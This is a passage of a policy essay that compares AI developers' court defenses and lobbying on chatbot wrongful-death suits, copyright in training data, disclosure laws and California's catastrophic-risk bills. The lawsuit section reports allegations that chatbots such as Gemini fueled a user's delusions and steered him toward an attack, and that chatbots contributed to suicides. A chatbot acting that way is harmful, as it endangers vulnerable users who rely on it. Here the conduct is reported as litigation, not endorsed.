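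The Raines' case has moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI and put them all on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 suits before him, and whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central question. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026.

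OpenAI made more traditional arguments in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026, it asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts have long hesitated to hold one party responsible for another's crime, but a ruling that developers never owe the public a warning would affect far more cases than this one.

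### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father sued Google for wrongful death and product liability on March 4, 2026, alleging that its chatbot, Gemini, fueled a series of delusions and directed Gavalas toward an attack near Miami's airport (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026). In a statement limited to this case, Google said that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline.

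In mid-May, Google asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that although the complaint describes Gemini's design, the claims really concern its output. Google argued that such claims have consistently failed under product law because courts want to avoid the First Amendment questions raised by applying rules for tangible goods to ideas, according to *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (MLex, 2026). *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google also called a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" unsuitable for product liability and said the father had no basis for his unfair-competition claims. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026.

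This challenges the distinction Conway drew in Garcia. A chatbot affects its users almost entirely through words, so a lawyer can redescribe nearly any complaint about its design as a complaint about its output. If the court agrees with Google, very few product claims against chatbots will survive.

Google has not clearly argued that negligence law can never apply, so it does not plainly fail the courtroom test. Still, its positions together would limit an injured family's legal options. In Hawaii it backed a bill that gave families no right to sue, and in California it is asking a court to rule out product liability. Both positions reduce its legal exposure, as the cost test predicts for a company following its own interests.

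Even if courts ruled that chatbot output is speech, developers would still face some liability, because people can sue over certain kinds of speech, such as defamation. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false accusations that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, allegedly made about him (Claims Journal, 2026).

The table sorts the main defenses by how much liability they would leave.

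| Defense | Company and case | What families could still claim if it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Something else caused the death | OpenAI, Raine | Everything, in other cases |
| The company had no role | Google, Garcia | Claims against the company that ran the chatbot |
| The user broke the terms of use | OpenAI, Raine | Reduced damages, or little if courts treat it as a complete defense |
| A chatbot, or its output, is not a product | Character.AI, Garcia; OpenAI, coordinated cases; Google, Gavalas | Negligence |
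| Section 230 gives immunity | OpenAI, Raine | Perhaps claims about design and warnings |
| The First Amendment protects the output | Character.AI, Garcia | Claims over unprotected speech, such as defamation |

### Whether a court filing shows a company's policy

Defense lawyers can reply that they plead every defense available, partly because a defendant that leaves one out of its answer may lose the right to use it later. On this view, OpenAI's lawyers raised Section 230 out of caution, and the defense is not evidence of what the company thinks the law should be.

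OpenAI's conduct in another case supports the reply. When Elon Musk sued the company, it pleaded 55 defenses, and Musk challenged them all. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to strike the whole list but agreed that OpenAI had pleaded too many, and she threw out some as irrelevant or redundant, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. A company that pleads so many defenses in a business dispute would probably do the same in a wrongful-death case, so OpenAI's immunity defense against the Raines does little to show which of the two readings is right.

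The reply is weaker for a motion to dismiss, because lawyers must choose which arguments to put first and don't need to include every defense. Character Technologies led with the First Amendment. Google argued that product law does not fit what Gemini writes, when it could have waited and defended the case on its hotline referrals and on causation. These choices are better evidence than a line in an answer, but still weak, since a successful motion also saves the cost of a trial.

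When a company's lobbying conflicts with its court pleadings, the lobbying is a better guide to its position. Ten months after OpenAI invoked Section 230 against the Raines, it supported SB 1119, which gives families a new right to sue. That support is hard to reconcile with a settled policy of escaping all liability for chatbot injuries. But most of the law's duties begin in July 2027, so supporting it did not weaken OpenAI's position in the cases it already faced. If the company dropped the immunity defense in those cases, it would be giving up something of value.

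New suits by state officials will soon also test a16z's argument that existing law is enough. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florda had brought a similar case in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that courts in nine states will now consider many of the same legal claims. The officials are using existing law, as a16z recommends in place of new liability. OpenAI can deny that it misled anyone without undermining a16z's argument, but the argument will look much weaker if OpenAI tells these courts that such laws cannot apply to chatbots at all.

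### Bills that would declare chatbots to be products

Legislators could decide for themselves whether chatbots are products. Illinois's HB 5044 states that they are, and that providers can be strictly liable for harm the chatbots cause. The bill follows a model written by EPIC (2026), a privacy-advocacy group that has backed similar provisions in several other states. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified for the bill on May 4, 2026. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers and deployers, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025).

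No frontier developer appears to have taken a public position on HB 5044, which is separate from SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill that Anthropic opposed. Developers' silence is poor evidence of their views, because companies ignore many bills they do not expect to pass.

A developer could reasonably object that HB 5044 would make chatbots refuse too many legitimate questions, which is much the same argument a16z makes against liability for misuse. But a developer that objects only to strict liability could ask for an amendment confirming that ordinary negligence law covers a chatbot's design, warnings and output. The amendment would let a family rely in court on the claim that existing law is enough, and it would require a company to concede nothing it had not already conceded to legislators.

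## Copyright in training data

Developers can more plausibly say they object on the merits in copyright than for most present-harm laws. When authors and publishers began suing over training data, no American court had decided whether a company may copy a work without permission to train a generative model (one that produces new text or images), so a company that denied liability was taking a side on an open question. But some developers also kept pirated copies, on which the law was clearer, and some fought rules on disclosing training data, which apply whether or not training is fair use.

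### How fair use works

To train a model on a work, a developer copies it several times while downloading or scanning the text, cleaning it, storing it, and running it through a program that adjusts the model's weights. Each unlicensed copy normally infringes copyright unless it is fair use, which American judges decide case by case by weighing four factors in the Copyright Act.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The second is the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a table of facts. The third is how much the defendant copied. The fourth is the effect on the market for the work.

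Developers copy whole books and articles, so the third factor seems to weigh against them. But courts have allowed complete copying when a transformative purpose required it, as when Google scanned millions of books to build a search tool. The training cases therefore depend mostly on the first and fourth factors.

Copyright owners describe three kinds of market harm. A model might reproduce their text, so people read it there instead of buying it. Developers might train on their work without paying license fees. Or a model might flood the market with competing works that don't copy anyone's text, which lawyers call market dilution. For example, a romance novelist could lose sales to thousands of machine-written romances even if none of them contains a sentence of hers. Dilution is the most dangerous theory for developers, because filters that stop a model from repeating its training data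 don't prevent it.

### The two rulings of June 2025

In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on their books was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought and destroy the paper copies. But he found that the company had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup dismissed their worry about competing works, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

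Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors but explained how other authors might win. He thought market dilution would often defeat a fair use defense. These plaintiffs lost because they had barely argued it and had no evidence for it. He wrote that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. Sag (2026) points out in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that Chhabria's discussion of dilution was dicta, meaning that it did not decide the case and is not binding.

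Two judges in the same federal district disagreed, within a week of each other, about the legal theory that poses the greatest risk to developers, so a company that called the theory unproven was right.

### Pirated copies

The law on pirated copies is harder to call untested. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that people who downloaded songs through Napster, a file-sharing service, were infringing copyright. In 2005 another rejected the fair use defense of a woman who said she was only sampling songs before deciding what to buy. But no court had decided whether a transformative purpose could excuse a pirated download. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of its training and excused them on the evidence before him, though he left open a claim that Meta had also uploaded pirated books to other people. His ruling gives developers a real argument about books they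 downloaded only to train a model, but it helps a company much less if it keeps pirated books in a permanent library whether or not it trains on them.

Anthropic, too, could have obtained books lawfully. Alsup's ruling quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of doing so. The company later bought and scanned millions of print books, which Alsup approved. Meta's record is more mixed because it explored licenses first. Individual authors, rather than publishers, often held the rights for AI training, but Meta could still have bought copies.

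Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The payment per book is four times the $750 minimum that American law sets for each infringed work, and far below the $150,000 maximum for deliberate infringement. Even at $30 a copy, buying those 482,000 books would have cost less than $15 million.

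The settlement is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because Reuters reports that a trial could have led to damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which any company would try to avoid. Anthropic's public statement is better evidence. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said Alsup's decision that training on books is fair use "remains the law today". But a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed this one because the case settled. Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are still suing Anthropic. Since Anthropic wants legislators to discount unproven theories, it should describe its own trial-court victory as equally provisional.

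### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in a court opinion. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. The contractor's staff based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

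The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, changed his mind about the case. In 2023 he largely refused to decide it without a trial because the parties disputed the facts. In February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. According to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, he was the first American judge to reach a conclusion on fair use in AI training.

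On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's copying was not fair use because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She noted that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", since it only returned passages from existing court opinions.

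The ruling weakens one simple defense of training, that copying is fair as long as users never see the copied text, because Ross lost even though its search engine never displayed a headnote. A frontier developer that trains on novels and news articles to build a general-purpose tool can still argue that its purpose is far from that of any single work in the training set. A newspaper will answer that many people now use chatbots to get the news. Copyright lawyers expect to test the reach of the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Third Circuit also ruled the other way on different facts in April 2026, finding that UpCodes, which publishes building codes online, had made transformative use of copyrighted technical standards. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could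 benefit AI companies*, thought that decision might help developers.

Outside groups split over the case roughly as they do over generative AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital-rights group, urged the court to rule for Ross, along with the Internet Archive, the consumer group Public Knowledge and two library associations. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use, although the group's members are authors. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the opposite view.

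Developers pass the independent-objector test on training itself. Some of their allies have their own interests, such as the Internet Archive, which lost a copyright case over lending scanned books. But since 2009, long before any frontier developer needed the argument, the law professor Sag has defended the kind of copying that training involves.

### What the courts have not decided

The largest pending case combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The plaintiffs include the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

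In October, OpenAI told Stein that training on news articles was transformative and that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. The news publishers also object to retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up an article and uses it to answer a question, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). A ruling that training is fair use would not settle that objection, because retrieval uses an article's text after training has finished.

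| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is it fair use to train a generative model on lawfully obtained works? | Alsup ruled for Anthropic; no appeals court has decided |
| Does market dilution count as harm? | Chhabria thought so, in remarks that bind no one; Alsup disagreed |
| Can a developer use pirated copies? | Alsup ruled against keeping them in a permanent library; Chhabria excused downloads made for training |
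| When does a model's output infringe? | Neither judge had to decide; publishers raise it before Stein |
| Is it fair use to retrieve articles to answer questions? | Publishers raise it before Stein |

OpenAI has a strong financial reason to contest all of these. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers say the case involves 10.8 million works. If each work qualified separately for the $750 minimum, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe about $8 billion. The cost test therefore doesn't help here.

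### Asking Washington to take a side

A company that believes a legal theory is unproven would normally want the courts to decide it. Several developers took roughly that position in 2023, when they told the U.S. Copyright Office that fair use could handle AI without new legislation. OpenAI warned that new laws might be premature.

In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI urged the government to preserve American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material. It wrote that if Chinese developers had the data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google praised copyright exceptions that let developers avoid "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data owners. Meta asked the administration to clarify that training on publicly available data is fair use. Anthropic made no request about copyright in its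 submission.

These requests are hard to reconcile with a wish only to avoid unproven theories, because in March 2025 no judge had yet ruled for the companies' own theory that training a generative model was fair use. OpenAI and Google can reply that they wanted to keep existing law as they understood it. That reply is weaker for Meta, because a president cannot decide what the Copyright Act means, and an official "clarification" would mostly have put pressure on judges who were about to decide.

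The government took the developers' side eighteen months later. In a filing to Stein on September 1, 2026, the Justice Department argued that training is fair use. Its lawyers said that compulsory "paid licensing" would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*) and called dilution a "deeply flawed" theory (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). They did not extend the fair use argument to everything a model writes. The filing does not bind the judge, so a developer can welcome it and still say that courts should decide.

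The filing is weak evidence that neutral experts agree with OpenAI. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that it surprised both the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office. The Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory in a May 2025 report, and President Trump fired its director that month. Techdirt, which has supported fair use for decades, supports the filing's argument in *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) but says the Justice Department has no credibility.

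Sag gives a better reason to reject compulsory licensing. He argues that licensing cannot scale to the billions of rights in a frontier model's training data, although organizations such as ASCAP, which collects fees for songwriters, can manage millions. Widely reported licensing deals cover a tiny fraction of what developers use.

If he is right, individual licenses are impractical, but Congress could still impose a levy, in which developers pay into a fund that distributes the money to creators. OpenAI did not suggest one in its 2025 submission. In 2024 it had promised to build Media Manager, a tool that would let creators exclude their work from training, but it missed its own 2025 deadline. Because the promise was voluntary, OpenAI would have failed the alternative test even if it had delivered the tool on time. Its licensing deals with news companies are enforceable contracts, but they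 protect only the companies that signed them.

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use ChatGPT's output to develop competing models, and in January 2025 the company said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have done so. Critics saw a double standard. The cases differ legally, because OpenAI relies on a contract that its users accept, while most authors never had a contract with OpenAI. Still, its argument that developers should be free to train models on text they can access is hard to reconcile with its objection to rivals training on ChatGPT's output.

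### Disclosure bills in California

Transparency laws are a clearer test of consistency, because a developer can disclose what it trained on whether or not the training was lawful. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. It must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The law does not require developers to list individual books or pay for them, and it specifies no penalty of its own.

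xAI sued to block AB 2013 three days before it took effect. The company argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets without compensation, that it compelled speech, and that it was too vague about how much detail a summary needs. OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries instead of suing. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own datasets, or its ways of cleaning them, were unusual enough to qualify.

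The vagueness complaint has some merit. "High-level summary" could mean a paragraph or fifty pages, and companies that wanted to say little took advantage of that. A redaction provision might resolve the trade-secret complaint. SB 53, the state's catastrophic-risk law, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but AB 2013 does not. If California added such a provision and xAI kept suing, the company's secrecy argument would look like a pretext.

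Other facts count against xAI. The European Union already requires developers to publish a summary of training data that names the largest websites they scraped, so part of what xAI wants to keep secret will become public anyway. In April 2025, the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey posted "delete all IP law", and xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that he agreed. Although a one-line post is not company policy, xAI soon asked a court to protect its trade secrets, which are also intellectual property.

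AB 412 would have gone further. It would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and to answer owners who asked about their own works. Owners could have sued developers that failed to comply. Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote the vetoed chatbot bill AB 1064, introduced AB 412 in 2025. It passed the Assembly, but in July she postponed the Senate's decision until 2026.

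The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the bill mostly because of the burden of compliance, rather than over whether training is legal. No complete, searchable list of copyrighted works exists, and the Copyright Office's registry usually records a work's title and owner but not its text. A developer with billions of web pages would struggle to match them to registrations, and one page can contain text, photographs and a logo with different owners. The foundation warned that small companies could not afford the work and that the law would strengthen the largest companies.

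That objection is serious and comes from a group that doesn't sell a model, so the opponents pass the independent-objector test. But it applies much more to a duty to identify every protected work than to a duty to answer a specific question, because an author who supplies the text of a novel has already done most of the matching for the developer. Lawmakers could have kept the duty to answer specific questions and exempted small companies.

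Technology trade groups also opposed AB 412. If the foundation was right that the bill would entrench the largest companies, those companies had a reason to welcome it, but they also had a reason to fear it, because copyright owners could learn from the disclosures whom to sue. Shavell's point about victims who cannot trace their harm applies to a novelist who does not know whether her book is in a training set. A developer that wants courts to settle copyright should therefore accept some way for owners to find out whether they have a claim. The trade groups' opposition is hard to reconcile with that position, though it does not establish what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI thought of the bill.

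### One code, two chapters

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to a natural experiment. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The same regulator oversees all three, and companies decided whether to sign within a few weeks of publication. If a company signed the safety chapter but rejected the copyright chapter, a general dislike of European regulation could not explain the difference.

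The copyright chapter calls for a company to adopt a copyright policy, respect machine-readable signals that exclude its web crawlers, avoid websites known for large-scale piracy, take steps against infringing output, and handle complaints from copyright owners. It does not require the company to pay those owners for training on their work.

| Company | Safety chapter | Copyright chapter | Stated reason |
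|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | The code advances transparency, safety and accountability |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Commitment to providing capable, secure models in Europe |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Hoped to give Europeans access to good AI tools, but worried about departures from EU copyright law and exposure of trade secrets |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Legal uncertainty, and measures that go beyond the AI Act |
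| xAI | Signed | Not signed | Supports AI safety, but considers the copyright provisions an "over-reach" |

Only xAI split its decision as the selective-responsibility reading predicts. Meta rejected both chapters, so it treated the two subjects alike. Google is the most useful counterexample because it signed the copyright chapter even though it complained about it.

Signing added little to a company's obligations, however, because the AI Act itself obliges every developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe to have a copyright policy and respect owners' opt-outs. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American filing with Recital 106 of the Act, under which these duties should apply wherever a company trains its model, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe from weaker rules elsewhere. Signing the code mostly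 gave a company a simpler way to show regulators that it complied, and it did not help the authors suing in California or New York.

The same fact makes xAI's refusal harder to explain by cost alone, because by refusing, xAI could avoid only the parts of the chapter that go beyond the law. It also accepted the safety chapter, which is longer and in many ways more demanding. xAI may object to copyright rules on principle, as Musk's post suggests. But it has opposed both the copyright chapter in Europe and a disclosure law in California, and neither would have required it to concede that training on copyrighted work is illegal.

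## Catastrophic-risk bills in California and New York

xAI's split decision on the European code is what one would expect from a company that accepts rules on future catastrophes and resists rules on present harm. Few other developers behaved that way in the United States. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the catastrophic-risk bills, and they and their trade associations used many of the arguments that companies made against discrimination and chatbot laws. For them, the kind of duty a bill imposed explains more than the kind of harm it addressed.

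### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, which no existing model did. Under the bill's requirements, as summarized by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely before training it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required developers to hire an outside auditor. It would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters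 to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

Much of this resembled what sixteen companies had promised in Seoul that May, but under SB 1047 a state board would issue guidance and a court could decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million or $30 million. Those penalties are small compared with a $500 million disaster, but the attorney general could also seek damages. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue, as GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations* notes. In that respect, it exposed companies to less liability than the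 chatbot laws California passed later.

### OpenAI's argument for federal rules

OpenAI objected mainly to California legislating on the subject. In an August 21 letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, chemical and nuclear dangers are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken everyone's defenses. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the state board only to say that the federal government should handle such things.

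The letter also listed subjects that states could properly regulate, including bias in hiring and deepfakes. On the selective-responsibility reading, a developer should instead want states to regulate distant catastrophes and leave discrimination alone. OpenAI said it was ready to work with state legislators on laws covering the subjects it listed. Colorado had passed one three months earlier, but nothing in the dispute over that law shows OpenAI doing so.

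OpenAI does poorly on the alternative test. It pointed to voluntary commitments, President Biden's executive order, and bills in Congress that would support the federal AI Safety Institute, research and education. None of the bills it endorsed would have made a developer liable for failing to prevent a catastrophe. Wiener had already warned that Republicans planned to repeal the executive order, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). President Trump repealed it in January 2025.

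### Missing standards and other people's misuse

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to Wiener in June 2024 that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He said nobody had yet developed benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required.

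Meta had promised in Seoul a month earlier to publish its own framework with tests and thresholds. It could answer that a company can promise to do its best with immature tests, but should not face penalties when experts disagree about what a good test is. Anthropic made nearly the same point, and said that applying its own framework to a first product had revealed many ambiguities. The objection is therefore reasonable, though it is a better argument for flexible requirements than for no requirements.

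Meta also complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might be held responsible for what other people did with their models. A coalition of trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce made the same complaint. The Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared a developer to an engine maker that must guarantee nobody will ever build a dangerous car around its engine.

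In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) rejected this kind of comparison. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to stop it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

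Anthropic's answer works best for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anyone can download and retrain Meta's Llama models, and the developer then loses much of its control. CalChamber gave the example of a stranger who retrains a model on weapons data the developer never used. Wiener had already amended the bill to clarify when a developer would stop being responsible for a modified model, but this remained a problem for Meta and largely not for OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's principle and its business interest both led it to oppose the bill, so the cost test cannot separate the two motives.

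CalChamber's complaint about guarantees is weaker. By late August the bill required "reasonable care", which a company can take and still fail to prevent a disaster. The coalition quoted that phrase in the same document and asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if some risk of misuse remained. Courts regularly decide such questions about cars and medicines. The coalition's objection to AB 1064, the chatbot bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, was much stronger, because that bill's test was whether a chatbot could foreseeably misbehave at all.

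People outside the large developers shared some of these concerns. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the bill's focus on hypothetical risks and its effect on open models. Mozilla (2024), writing with the research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, asked legislators to match each party's responsibility to its ability to cause or reduce harm. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face supported the goal of making developers accountable but told Fortune that the bill overlooked public bodies and groups of researchers who train large models together (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Hugging Face depends on open models, so it had a stake too. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. The developers'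 objections about open models pass the independent-objector test, but their other objections pass it less clearly.

### What Anthropic asked for and got

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in June 2024 that the regulation in SB 1047 came too early. A month later the company offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes.

Anthropic objected mainly to punishment before any harm had occurred. It read the July text as letting the state sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol. Wiener was saying publicly that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, so either one of them had misread the bill or its wording was unclear. Anthropic proposed letting each company write its own protocol and penalizing it before any harm only for failing to publish or follow the protocol, lying about it, or creating an imminent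 catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Legislators adopted some of these changes in mid-August. The table compares six of Anthropic's requests with the amended bill and with SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 (2025) |
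|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders, and audits stayed | Fines for failing to publish, report or follow one's own framework |
| After a catastrophe, judge a developer's care partly by the quality of its protocol | Adopted | No liability provision |
| Abolish the new Frontier Model Division | Abolished; some powers moved to another agency | No such division |
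| Drop checks on cloud-computing customers | Kept | None |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | 72 hours kept | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not narrowed as asked | Cover employees who handle serious safety risks, but not contractors |

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, and called the remaining burdens manageable.

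Anthropic does well on the cure test. It said in July that it might or might not support the bill if legislators accepted only some of its changes. They accepted some, and Anthropic moved most of the way to support while the bill still contained audits, a duty of care and penalties. Anthropic also passes the alternative test, because it proposed a specific form of liability. That proposal still left Anthropic in charge of its own safeguards, and by Shavell's reasoning lawsuits deter least when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. But a developer that only wanted to avoid paying damages would have been very unlikely to volunteer to share liability for a terrorist's misuse of its model.

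### What the other companies did after the amendments

OpenAI wrote its letter on the same day as Anthropic, about the same amended bill, and opposed the bill outright. It objected to state law as such, which no amendment could have fixed, so the cure test is little help in judging OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's later support for state laws on the same dangers is more informative.

Google's registered position, "Oppose Unless Amended", allowed for a cure. But neither Google nor Meta went on to support the amended bill, and the trade groups' opposition hardened. In an alert, CalChamber acknowledged that legislators had addressed some complaints, such as the penalty of perjury for false statements, but said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. In September, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto and repeated that "there was no fixing this bill". A coalition that rules out any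 fix in advance fails the cure test almost by definition, unless its fundamental objection is sound.

The bill set its cost threshold by "average market prices of cloud compute". NetChoice (2024), writing with the Chamber of Progress and others, pointed out that large customers negotiate their own prices, so nobody could reliably say what the average was. SB 53 fixed this by using the amount of computing and the company's revenue instead, but the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

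Continued opposition did not prove bad faith, however. On August 19, House science committee Democrats wrote that the amendments had improved the bill but that "substantial problems" remained (House Science Committee Democrats). They were not selling AI models, although several represented districts where many technology workers live.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also said the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

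He rejected OpenAI's main argument in the same message, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also said that consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable, so the veto gave little support to companies that wanted no binding duties.

His own reasons fit poorly with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and does nothing about smaller specialized models. He may have accepted its narrowness because a narrow law does less damage when it mostly requires disclosure, but that would mean he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about the narrowness he had criticized.

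### SB 53 and disclosure without liability

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes. Wiener based SB 53 partly on the group's June 2025 report. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents. It sets no particular safety standard and creates no liability for a catastrophe.

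Legislators weakened the bill further in response to its opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, although a company could face fines for several violations.

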